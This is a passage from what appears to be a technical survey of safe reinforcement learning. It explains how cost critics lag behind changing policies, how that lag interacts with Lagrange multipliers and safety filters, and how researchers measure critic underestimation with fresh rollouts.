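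A replay buffer also adds lag, because its stored states come mostly from earlier policies even if the algorithm draws every next action from the current one. If the policy began to visit a new area 1,000 steps ago and the buffer holds a million transitions, at most one sample in 1,000 comes from that area. The critic therefore rarely updates its estimates there, and the effective closing rate is far below its nominal value. If the algorithm also takes the next actions from the buffer, the critic's estimates reflect the mixture of policies that filled it. For a walker whose $p$ drifts steadily, that mixture matches the walker as it was half a buffer ago, so a buffer that takes 10,000 policy updates to replace its contents would add a delay of 5,000 updates.

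### Delayed data in language model training

The clearest recent evidence on delayed data comes from training language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Long responses are slow to generate, so many systems train asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides a response's age into the updates made while it is being generated and those made while it waits to be used. In the paper's experiments, allowing older responses slowed early learning.

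*BRACE* proves that ordinary training on such responses brings the critic to the value function of the policy that generated them. In the simplest case, every token's target is the final reward of the whole response. With no bootstrapping to slow the critic down, the remaining lag comes entirely from the age of the data. Measured during training, the gap between the two policies' values was largest near the start of a response and shrank towards the end, as the performance difference lemma predicts.

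*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about what the critic learns. Most asynchronous methods correct for old data only when they update the policy, by reweighting or discarding tokens whose probability has changed. *COPC* shows that this leaves the value estimates tied to how the old policy would have continued. Its method also corrects the returns used to train the critic, and removing this correction lowered performance on both mathematics and search tasks. These critics estimate reward, and no one compared their estimates with a cost limit. But the argument about which policy the critic converges to depends only on which policy generated the data, so it applies equally to costs.

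### Step sizes that make the lag vanish

The same balance between learning and drift appears in convergence proofs in terms of step sizes. Let $\beta$ be the critic's step size and $\eta$ the policy's. Each policy update moves the critic's ideal parameters by an amount that corresponds to $D$ and is roughly proportional to $\eta$. The closing rate is proportional to $\beta$, so the lag is proportional to $\eta/\beta$.

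The proofs track $e_t$, the gap between the critic's parameters and those it would reach if the policy stood still. A typical recursion has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_{t+1}\|^2 \le (1 - \kappa\beta_t)\,\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2 + \text{noise} + \text{drift},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the task. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) has a shrinking factor of $1 - \alpha_t(1-\gamma_c)$, the same form as on the ledge. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the movement of the ideal parameters in a separate "slow-drift term".

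The lag disappears in the long run if both step sizes shrink to zero and the policy's shrinks faster. Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain that the policy then becomes almost static relative to the critic. Most earlier results on how fast actor-critic methods converge instead covered designs in which the critic runs a whole loop of updates for each policy update. This gives the critic time to catch up but requires choosing the loop's length.

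Constrained problems add a Lagrange multiplier, which should change more slowly than both the policy and the critic. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this requirement to Vivek Borkar's 2005 work. If the multiplier changes before the policy has adapted, the policy never settles, so the values the critic has to learn keep changing too.

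Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, worked out how quickly such a method converges. They consider the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum. In their algorithm the critic's step size shrinks as $t^{-\omega}$ and the policy's as $t^{-\sigma}$, with $\omega < \sigma$. The critic's squared error, averaged over the run, is at most of order

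$$\frac{1}{t^{1-\omega}} + \frac{\log t}{t^{\omega}} + \frac{1}{t^{2(\sigma-\omega)}}.$$

The terms come from the initial error, the sampling noise and the lag, in that order. The lag term is the squared ratio of the two step sizes, which matches the simple model.

Panda and Bhatnagar choose step-size exponents of 0.4 for the critic, 0.6 for the policy and 1 for the multiplier. If all three step sizes start at 1, they fall to about 0.004, 0.00025 and 0.000001 after a million updates. With these exponents, the noise and the lag shrink at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The critic's exponent is two-thirds of the policy's, the same $D^{2/3}$ compromise as in the ledge example.

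The algorithm then needs about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy at which the squared gradient of the Lagrangian (the objective including the weighted constraints) is at most $\epsilon$ plus a term for the critic's approximation error. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about 5.7 times as many steps. Two-timescale methods without constraints need the same order of steps, so the extra timescale does not worsen the rate.

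The guarantee does not ensure safety, because the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and can be small even when the policy violates the constraint. The algorithm also sets the multiplier from a running average of observed constraint costs, not from the critic's output. That average follows the simple model without bootstrapping, so it lags much less than a bootstrapping critic with the same step size.

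### Constant step sizes and neural networks

Panda and Bhatnagar's theorem assumes that the critic is linear in fixed features and that its learning equation has a unique solution for every policy. It also assumes that the agent's state settles quickly into a stable long-run distribution under every policy. Most safe reinforcement learning in practice uses neural networks, with step sizes that stay constant or shrink only a little.

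With constant step sizes, the ratio $\eta/\beta$ does not go to zero, so the lag settles at a positive level, as in the simple model. With a neural network, there may be no single closing rate. An update for one state changes the estimates for others, and a small change in the policy can require a large change in the network's weights. The scale of the target can also change. Vasan and colleagues report that bootstrapped targets in a simulated humanoid task can range from −20 to 8,000 during training.

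*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* bounds the critic's squared error for constant step sizes, $\eta$ for the policy and $\beta$ for the critic. The part of the bound that comes from the moving policy scales with $(\eta/\beta)^2$, so halving the policy's step size relative to the critic's divides that part by about four. Critic errors also distort the policy's updates, so the bound multiplies all the errors by $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ also grows with $(\eta/\beta)^2$ and must stay below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not support a universal rule such as making the critic five to ten times faster than the policy. Because of its assumptions about the critic, the theorem does not cover neural PPO in general.

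If the policy learns from full returns ($\lambda = 1$), $\rho$ is zero however slowly the critic learns, because the critic's errors cancel out of the average policy update. The critic can still lag, though, and in safe reinforcement learning a multiplier or safety filter that uses its output would then receive an out-of-date estimate.

The same analysis extends to gradients that arrive late. The longer the delay, the smaller the critic's step size has to be. Suppose each correction in the simple model uses the error from $k$ updates ago. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the critic still catches up if $k$ is 30, but from 31 on its overshoots grow without limit. Raising $\alpha$ to reduce lag can therefore backfire if the data or gradients arrive late.

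### Rapidly changing policies

Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, study a critic that the algorithm refits only rarely while the policy changes in every episode. If the critic is trained to estimate the current policy's value, it is accurate only for the policy at the last refit. In their analysis, the total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the guarantee is no longer useful. Trying to keep the critic current also triggers far more refits.

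Tan and colleagues solve the moving-target problem by training the critic to estimate the value of the optimal policy, which stays fixed during training. For costs, the corresponding fixed target would be the value under the least costly policy. But checking whether the current policy stays within a cost limit requires an estimate of that policy's own cost, so a critic used for this check cannot avoid the moving target in this way.

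### Critics as slow as the policy, or slower

Learning can converge even when the critic is no faster than the policy. In *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), the policy and the critic learn on the same timescale, and the proof bounds the policy's shortfall and the critic's tracking error together. For several agents learning together, *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives step sizes for which the error from the moving target becomes negligible in the long run.

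Such results are possible because $D$ is not constant. As the policy approaches a good solution, its updates get smaller, so the critic's target changes more slowly even if the step sizes don't shrink. This helps little early in training, when the policy is changing fastest and is often least safe.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) go further in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* and reverse the usual order, so that the policy learns fastest, the critic more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The usual order imitates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy thoroughly before improving it. The reversed order imitates value iteration, in which the policy always responds to the latest value estimates and the estimates then move one step. Since the policy has already adapted to the critic, it changes only as fast as the critic's estimates do.

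With the reversed order, the critic's error still goes to zero in theory, and the number of steps needed falls from about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ to about $\epsilon^{-2}$. Methods with a single timescale achieve the same rate, but Panda and Bhatnagar argue that only separate timescales guarantee long-run stability. The separation in their algorithm is slight, however. Ignoring constants, the policy's step size after $n$ steps is $\sqrt{\ln(n+1)}$ times the critic's, or about 3.7 times after a million steps.

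One study compared six constrained algorithms on three simulated safety tasks, with ten runs each. In two tasks, every algorithm eventually met the cost threshold of 0.2. In the third, all but one did, and the exception used the conventional order, in which the critic learns fastest. A reversed-order method earned the most reward in two of the three tasks. These results make the reversed order a viable alternative for reaching a good final policy, but they provide little evidence about lag during training, because the study measured reward and constraint cost, not the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

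## How the critic and the policy shape each other

The algorithm trains the policy on the critic's output, so an error in the critic affects how the policy changes, and those changes affect the error in turn. This mutual influence, or co-adaptation, can occur through the Lagrange multiplier, the data the critic learns from, and a safety filter if the agent has one. The simple model of lag leaves it out by assuming that the true cost value rises by $D$ with every update, whatever the critic's output.

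### The multiplier loop

Suppose the walker on the ledge is getting bolder, and his true cost value has just passed the limit of 0.20.

1. The critic lags, so its estimate is still below 0.20 and the algorithm keeps lowering the multiplier.
2. With less weight on cost, the policy gets bolder faster. The lag grows with the speed of change, so the estimate falls further behind.
3. The estimate eventually reaches the limit and the multiplier starts to rise, but from its lowest point. The policy keeps getting bolder until the multiplier is large enough to outweigh the reward for speed.
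4. Once the policy slows down, the lag changes sign. The estimate stays above the limit after the true value has dropped below it, so the multiplier keeps rising and the walker ends up slower than he needs to be.

With $D = 0.002$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, as before, the true value is 0.24 when the estimate reaches 0.20. The multiplier then takes another 20 updates to climb back to where it was when the walker passed the limit, by which time the true value is 0.28. This calculation keeps $D$ fixed. If the weaker penalty raises $D$ to 0.003, the lag grows from 0.04 to 0.06.

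*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the arrangement as a feedback system. The multiplier acts like an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors, and it lags because the system it controls changes with the policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that for a fixed policy the ideal penalty is zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, so a delayed cost estimate can delay the whole response.

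The lag model needs only two more equations to show the overshoot. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier that would hold the policy exactly at the limit $d$. Then, near the limit,

$$V_{k+1} = V_k - a(V_k - d) - b(\lambda_k - \lambda^*), \qquad \hat{V}_{k+1} = \hat{V}_k + \alpha(V_k - \hat{V}_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta(\hat{V}_k - d).$$

Here $a$ is how quickly the policy settles when the multiplier stays fixed, $b$ is how strongly the multiplier pushes cost down, and $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size. If the updates are small and the estimate is exact, swings around the limit always die out. With a lagging critic they die out only if

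$$b\eta < a(a + \alpha).$$

The table shows the results for $a = 0.02$ and $b\eta = 0.0004$. A swing is the time the cost value spends on one side of the limit.

| Critic | Fraction of error closed per update | Length of a swing in updates | Size relative to the previous swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | all of it | 180 | 16% |
| Learns from full returns | 0.05 | 180 | 37% |
| Bootstraps | 0.000625 | 900 | 99% |

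With the bootstrapping critic, the walker alternates almost indefinitely between being too bold and too cautious. His swings would grow if $b\eta$ were 0.0005, whereas with the critic that learns from full returns, they would not grow unless $b\eta$ exceeded 0.0014.

Adding a penalty proportional to the current excess, $\kappa(\hat{V} - d)$, raises the upper limit on $b\eta$ to $(a+\alpha)(a+b\kappa)$, even though the penalty uses the same lagging estimate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed such a term, along with one for the trend in cost, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents their method as a way to reduce oscillation and overshoot. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses immediate feedback when a network gives each state its own multiplier. Oscillation is worse in that setting, partly because the network can spread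 a high penalty from a hazard to nearby safe states.

Old data can cause the same overshoot without any critic. In preliminary experiments for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers updated the multipliers very often, using a large set of samples that came mostly from earlier policies. The multipliers overshot significantly and had trouble settling. In one set of tasks, the final algorithm averages the cost over only the latest 2,000 transitions and updates the multipliers once every 2,000 steps. The policy still changes ten times during those steps, so the data are recent but not strictly on-policy. Using fewer transitions would make the cost estimate more current but noisier.

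Cheng's (2026) master's thesis, *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, examines an algorithm that uses its cost critic both to score actions and to adjust the multiplier. These two uses are compatible only in the limit of infinite training. Cheng instead adjusts the multiplier using a rolling buffer of observed returns. Because the buffer holds up to 8,000 returns, it also lags behind a changing policy, but errors in the critic no longer directly affect the multiplier.

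### When the policy exploits the critic

Even if the multiplier uses only observed costs, the policy still learns from the critic which actions to avoid. The critic in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* that drifted to about −800 was part of such an algorithm. Its policy minimized the multiplier times the critic's output, and nothing stopped that output from going below zero. When the critic's estimate for an action is too low, the policy moves towards that action, the low estimate enters the critic's training target for the previous step, and the policy then finds an action with an even lower estimate. The run's reward also collapsed.

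A multiplier based on real costs can make this worse, because it rises when the agent keeps exceeding its budget and pushes the policy harder towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The remedy in that paper was to keep the critic's output at or above zero. This rules out impossible negative values but still allows an estimate of 0.1 when the true cost is 0.5.

The relative learning rates of the policy and the critic mattered on the paper's navigation tasks, where the policy's rate was 200 times smaller. Raising the policy's rate to 60 times its original value reduced the reward on one task to roughly zero. But on the velocity tasks the two networks trained with equal rates, so the 200-fold difference is not always necessary.

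The multiplier can also destabilize the critic. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which an agent trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, before a feasible one replaced it. The multiplier and the policy updates kept growing, the critic's loss diverged, and performance collapsed. Normalizing the multipliers so that all the weights summed to 1 kept training stable. The algorithm used a separate critic for each cost, so the growing multiplier did not enter the critics' targets directly. It presumably destabilized the critics by changing the policy faster than they could adapt.

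### The data loop

A critic learns about a danger from transitions in which the agent encounters it, and a cautious policy produces few of those. To estimate the 2% chance of falling on a fast step with a standard error of half a percentage point, the critic needs about 780 fast steps. If the walker goes fast with probability $p = 0.5$, collecting them takes about 1,600 total steps. At $p = 0.1$ it takes 7,800, and at $p = 0.01$ it takes 78,000.

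At $p = 0.0001$, a buffer of 100,000 steps contains about ten fast steps, and four out of five such buffers contain no fall. A critic trained on a buffer without falls has no evidence that going fast is dangerous. If speed earns a reward, the policy drifts back towards fast steps until the walker falls often enough for the critic to relearn the danger.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in deep Q-learning, where a network estimates the reward of each action and the agent usually takes the best one. A large penalty for a catastrophe does not help for long, because the network's estimates stop steering the agent away from it soon after the last examples leave the replay buffer. Keeping every transition forever only postpones the problem, because states the agent no longer visits become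 a vanishing share of the training samples, and the network's estimates for them degrade as it learns about other states. The paper shows the failure on a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions, which can be solved by hand, and reports similar behavior in the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

Forgetting causes a fitting error, which is distinct from staleness, and the two problems call for opposite treatment of old data. Discarding old data quickly keeps the training states close to those the current policy visits, but it also removes the record of rare disasters. One option is to keep the old transitions but sample each next action from the current policy.

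Lipton and colleagues train a separate "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the states just before it to a danger buffer, which always supplies half of the model's training samples. The algorithm then penalizes the agent for entering states with a high predicted danger. With this penalty, the agent avoided catastrophe indefinitely on the toy problem, and it scored higher and lost fewer lives on the Atari game Asteroids.

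The danger buffer protects against forgetting, but its labels can go out of date. If an early policy crashed from some state, that state stays in the buffer as dangerous even after the agent has learned to handle it. A short prediction window limits this problem because the policy has less time to affect whether a crash follows. But Lipton and colleagues found that if the window is too short, the model detects danger only when catastrophe is already inevitable, and the penalty does not seem to help.

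### The filter loop

With a safety filter, the critic's estimates also determine which actions the agent may take, and those actions determine what the estimates should be. For example, a filter might block any action with an estimated cost above 0.10 for a walker who would otherwise go fast on half of his steps.

- If the filter allows fast steps, the walker's cost value is 0.503 and a fast step has a cost of 0.508, so the filter should block it.
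- If the filter blocks fast steps, the walker never falls. One fast step followed by slow ones has a cost of only 0.02, so the filter should allow it.

An accurate critic does not help here, because either blocking or allowing fast steps changes the walker's behavior in a way that makes the decision wrong. If the critic learned gradually, its estimate would hover around the threshold. The filter would then let through about 9% of the fast steps he attempts, so he would go fast on 4.5% of all steps, the rate at which a fast step has a cost of 0.10. A consistent filter exists on this ledge only if the threshold is below 0.02, where it always blocks fast steps, or at least 0.508, where it never blocks them.

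Srinivasan and colleagues designed their 2020 method, SQRL, around the mutual dependence between the critic and the policy. Its safety critic estimates the discounted probability of failure under the filtered policy, which is the agent's policy without the actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The critic therefore helps define the policy whose risk it estimates. In pre-training, the agent learns the critic and a first policy in a setting where failures do no harm, such as a simulator. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task with the filter in place. If no sampled action passes the filter, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

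In data from early, reckless policies, reckless actions follow cautious ones, so the critic overestimates the cost of a cautious action. Without a filter, the agent would keep taking that action and the new data would correct the estimate. If a filter blocks the action, the agent may rarely or never take it again, so the estimate can stay too high.

SQRL trains its critic on a small separate buffer of recent runs in which risky actions were blocked. The SQRL paper reports that this gave better estimates of the failure probability. During pre-training, SQRL also favors actions with an estimated risk just below the blocking threshold, so that the data keep covering the boundary between allowed and blocked actions.

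In theory, the Bellman target takes the next action $a'$ from the filtered policy, but the implementation draws it from the unfiltered one. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early in training, the critic expects most actions to fail, so the filter would reject many safe ones. Later, this shortcut can make the critic too pessimistic, because it estimates the risk of a policy the agent never follows. For the walker who would go fast half the time, it gives a fast step a cost of 0.508 even if the filter blocks all his later fast steps and the true cost is 0.02. The shortcut does remove the circularity in the ledge example, because the estimates no longer depend on the filter.

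Their safety theorem states that every policy encountered during fine-tuning keeps its failure probability below $\epsilon$. It assumes that:

- the critic is exact for every state-action pair the agent has experienced;
- the pre-training data cover everything the agent does in fine-tuning;
- a safe action is always available;
- any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.

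The first assumption rules out both staleness and fitting error. Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis but not in their experiments. The analysis relies heavily on the last assumption. If every directly dangerous action has an immediate risk above the threshold, an accurate critic will reject it whatever the agent does afterwards. In the ledge example, this requires a threshold below 0.02, which is the range where a consistent filter that blocks fast steps exists. The default threshold in the experiments was 0.1.

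The SQRL experiments also used a default discount factor of 0.7, so a failure ten steps ahead counted less than 3% as much as an immediate one. The critic's estimates therefore depend much less on the policy's later actions than they would with a discount factor of 0.99. In the main results, a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often without a safety critic.

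Srinivasan and colleagues also compared training the critic online with not doing so on the four-legged robot. With online training, the failure rate during pre-training was steadier and lower on average, and the reward during fine-tuning was higher, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. This evidence is qualitative: it comes from plotted curves for one robot, and the text doesn't quantify the effect. It suggests that a critic that isn't updated as the policy changes can overestimate danger as well as underestimate it.

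### A safety critic and a policy that define each other

Rao and colleagues write the mutual dependence into the equations themselves. Their safety critic does not add up costs. It uses a safety margin $g(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states, and looks for the lowest margin on the future trajectory, so higher values are safer. Without the adversarial disturbance that the full version includes, the safety value of a policy $\pi$ is

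$$Y_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\; \mathbb{E}\big[Y_\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big]\big\}.$$

A second function, the joint value, adds up rewards but cannot rise much above the safety value:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\big\{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\; Y_\pi(s,a)\big\}.$$

The policy $\pi$ takes the action with the highest joint value in each state. An action that yields a large reward but leads to failure gets a low joint value, so the policy avoids it. The solution is a pair $(Q^*, Y^*)$ in which $Y^*$ is the safety value of the policy derived from $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ solves the second equation with $Y^*$ as the cap. If training changes $Q$ and the policy with it, the old $Y$ is out of date and caps $Q$ at the wrong level.

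If the policy stays fixed, each update of $Y$ is a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single answer. The same holds for $Q$ if $Y$ stays fixed.

The combination loses this property because the policy can switch abruptly. Suppose the walker always takes the step with the higher value, and a slow step has a value of 5.01 and a fast one 5.00. He never goes fast, so his cost value is 0. If the value of a fast step rises by 0.02, he always goes fast and his cost value jumps to 0.671. A contraction cannot turn a change of 0.02 into one of 0.671. The usual argument for convergence therefore no longer applies, though this does not prove that learning fails.

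Rao and colleagues recover a convergence result by having the safety critic learn on a fast timescale and the joint value on a slow one. Standard two-timescale theory also requires the safety value to change smoothly with the joint value, and this condition fails wherever two actions tie. The proof therefore allows a set of possible safety critics at a tie and lets the joint value follow an average over them.

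The result has two parts. If the joint value starts close enough to one whose policy is safe, the idealized learning process moves it closer, and its policy stays safe once it gets there. If learning ends up in that neighborhood, it converges to the highest reward any safe policy can earn. Both parts apply to finite tables of values, and neither guarantees that the agent behaves safely while it explores.

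The second part also requires the designer to multiply the safety margin by a large enough constant $K$, so that the cap does not cut off rewards that the agent could earn safely. A sufficient value is

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\delta$ is the lowest safety value that any safe policy reaches, before scaling. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 10,100. If a safe policy can come arbitrarily close to the edge of failure, no finite $K$ is enough to guarantee the best reward.

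Rao and colleagues tested the exact method on a small control problem with 60,379 states. The reward draws an object towards position 1.2, but the object must stay between −1 and 1. They computed the safety critic to convergence before each update of the joint value, so it was never stale. No version violated the constraint. With $K = 20{,}000$, the policy matched the best possible safe reward, but with $K = 10{,}000$ it fell short by 0.54 on average. A simpler method fell short by only 0.30. It computes a safety value for the safest possible policy in advance and picks the most rewarding action among those that keep the object safe.

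The larger experiments used neural networks on 11 simulated locomotion tasks, with an adversary pushing the robot. Over 1,500 test runs per task, the average cost never exceeded 0.03 per episode. The Lagrangian methods were much less consistent, although they earned more reward on some tasks. A conventional safety filter kept the average cost at or below 0.05 on nine of the tasks, but earned less reward on all except one.

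The neural version is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The safety critic's learning rate is always twice the joint critic's, but the proof requires this ratio to grow without bound. For each task, Rao and colleagues chose the largest $K$ that produced no violations or instability, so the low costs partly reflect that tuning. They also raised the safety critic's discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training, so its horizon was shorter early on, when the policy was changing fastest. The reported results are rewards and costs, which do not measure how closely the safety critic matched the current policy.

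### Critics that combine reward and cost

Some algorithms train a single critic on the combined signal $r - \lambda c$. The value it has to learn is $Q_r^\pi - \lambda Q_C^\pi$, where $Q_r^\pi$ is the value for reward alone. This critic goes out of date whenever the multiplier changes, even if the policy does not. Between an old and a new policy and multiplier, the value changes by

$$\underbrace{\Delta Q_r - \lambda_{\text{new}}\,\Delta Q_C}_{\text{change of policy}} \;-\; \underbrace{(\lambda_{\text{new}} - \lambda_{\text{old}})\,Q_C^{\text{old}}}_{\text{change of multiplier}}.$$

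Suppose the walker goes fast on half of his steps, and the multiplier rises by 0.01 per update. His combined value then falls by about 0.005 per update, even though he walks as before. A bootstrapping critic with $\alpha = 0.05$ has a time constant of about 1,000 updates for this walker, so its estimate eventually stays about 5 too high. In effect, it weighs cost by the multiplier from 1,000 updates ago, which was 10 lower. The policy trained on this critic therefore receives too small a penalty just when the algorithm is trying to increase the penalty.

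With separate critics for reward and cost, the algorithm can calculate $\hat{Q}_r - \lambda \hat{Q}_C$ with the latest multiplier, and neither critic has to relearn when $\lambda$ changes. *Why Dedicated Critics*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that changes in the multipliers bias a single combined critic but not separate critics. In its experiments on a simulated power system with several constraints, only the version with separate critics satisfied the constraints. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adopted separate critics in 2021 for the same practical reason.

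Separate critics remove only the direct effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. Cheng also keeps the reward and cost estimates apart, but the agent chooses the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_r - \lambda \hat{Q}_C$. A small change in $\lambda$ can therefore immediately change which action the agent chooses, while the cost critic's estimates are still for the previous policy.

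## Measuring whether a cost critic is out of date

In the ledge example, the true cost value follows from $p$, so the critic's error is easy to calculate. In a real task the true value is unknown, so researchers estimate it from new runs of the current policy.

### The fresh-rollout test

The test is to run the current policy for $N$ new episodes, average the discounted cost, and subtract that average from the critic's estimate for the same starting states:

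$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat{V}_C\big(s_0^{(i)}\big) - \sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t^{(i)}\Big].$$

A negative gap means that the critic underestimates the cost. The gap is the critic's whole error, whatever the cause.

The new episodes have to include the same randomness in the policy that the critic's estimate assumes. Some evaluations remove that randomness by always taking the most likely action. The careful walker, who goes fast on one step in ten, would then never go fast and never fall, so the critic's correct estimate of 0.167 would look like an overestimate.

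The gap also needs the right yardstick, because designers often set the limit on the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert one into the other with

$$d = d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

where $T$ is the episode length. In their navigation tasks, a limit of 10 over 400 steps with $\gamma = 0.975$ becomes a limit of 1.0 on the cost value. A gap of −0.5 would therefore be half of the budget. The conversion is exact only if costs fall evenly over the episode.

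The measured gap also includes sampling error. Suppose the walker has moved from $p = 0.10$ to $p = 0.15$ and the critic's estimate has not changed, so the true gap is 0.167 − 0.231 = −0.064. The discounted cost of a single walk has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the average over 100 walks has a standard error of 0.028. That is small enough to suggest that the critic is wrong, but too large to tell whether the walker is over the limit of 0.20. With 1,000 walks, the standard error drops to 0.009, which is small enough to clearly detect the excess of 0.031.

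The critic's training loss can't replace this test. Near the limit, a bootstrapping critic whose estimate is 0.04 too low differs from its average training target by only about 0.0005, because the target contains nearly the same error.

The accuracy of a one-step cost model doesn't show whether a cost critic has kept up with the policy either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) provides good evidence about a one-step model by comparing predicted and actual immediate cost over the first million interactions on three simulated robot tasks. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.004, or roughly 3% of the peak cost on two of the tasks.

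### Underestimation with a replay buffer

In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran the test on SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. At intervals during training on two example tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. They reported the size of the gap only as curves.

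Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), has two parts. The first replaces the single cost critic with an ensemble of four or six, which learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The algorithm then uses the ensemble's mean plus $k$ standard deviations:

$$\hat{Q}_C^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}_i\,\hat{Q}_C^{\,i} + k \cdot \text{std}_i\,\hat{Q}_C^{\,i}.$$

In most tasks $k$ was 0.5. The second part, the augmented Lagrangian, trains the policy with the weight $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \kappa(\hat{Q}_C^{\text{UCB}} - d)\}$ in place of $\lambda$, averaged over sampled states and actions. The weight on cost then responds immediately when the estimate crosses the limit.

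With $k = 0$, the agent violated the constraint far more often, and on two navigation tasks it never learned a policy that satisfied the constraint. With $\kappa = 0$, reward and cost oscillated severely. On a simulated hopping robot, the ensemble's upper estimate started above the true cost and approached it as the critics' estimates grew closer together. On a harder task, where a robot has to press the right button among obstacles, the upper estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attributed this to how rarely the agent incurred a cost there.

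CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, where a policy bids for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and has to deliver each one's target return on investment. The table compares CAL with CUP, the baseline that earned the most every week.

| Week | Payments, CAL (thousands, normalized) | Payments, CUP | Violation rate, CAL | Violation rate, CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656.31 | 433.33 | 30.55% | 31.86% |
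| 2 | 372.51 | 116.89 | 23.04% | 22.63% |
| 3 | 208.65 | 59.47 | 18.15% | 20.88% |
| 4 | 226.37 | 95.80 | 17.26% | 19.50% |

CAL has a large advantage in payments and a small one in constraint satisfaction, but these numbers measure the policies, not the accuracy of the critics.

### Underestimation with fresh data

Cost critics can underestimate cost even in algorithms that learn only from the latest policy's data, so old data in the replay buffer may not fully explain the gap in SAC-Lagrangian. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested two such algorithms, CPO (Achiam and colleagues) and the multiplier method PID Lagrangian (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel). Each true value was an average over 1,000 episodes. The critics underestimated the cost consistently and significantly across several tasks,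 but this paper too gives the gap only as curves.

Gao and colleagues call their remedy Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). It keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and adds an artificial cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{m \in N_k(s)} \frac{\xi}{\ell(s,m)^2 + \xi}}.$$

Here $N_k(s)$ is the set of the 10 most similar states in memory, $\ell$ is the distance between two states after compression, and $\xi$ is 0.001. The critic's target becomes $c + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat{Q}_C(s',a')$. The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. The algorithm determines which is the case using the discounted cost along episodes from the current policy, so the remedy includes a version of the fresh-rollout test. $\beta$ also includes a factor that shrinks over time, so the artificial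 cost eventually disappears.

The main experiments covered four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six runs of 10 million steps per method. With MICE, the gap approached zero and violations fell sharply, while reward stayed comparable to the baselines'. The memory did more than make the agent generally cautious. When Gao and colleagues replaced the artificial cost with a constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

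They also tried two critics, using the larger of their estimates as the training target, a common defense against minimisation bias. This reduced the gap on two navigation tasks but did not close it.

### A record of the gap through training

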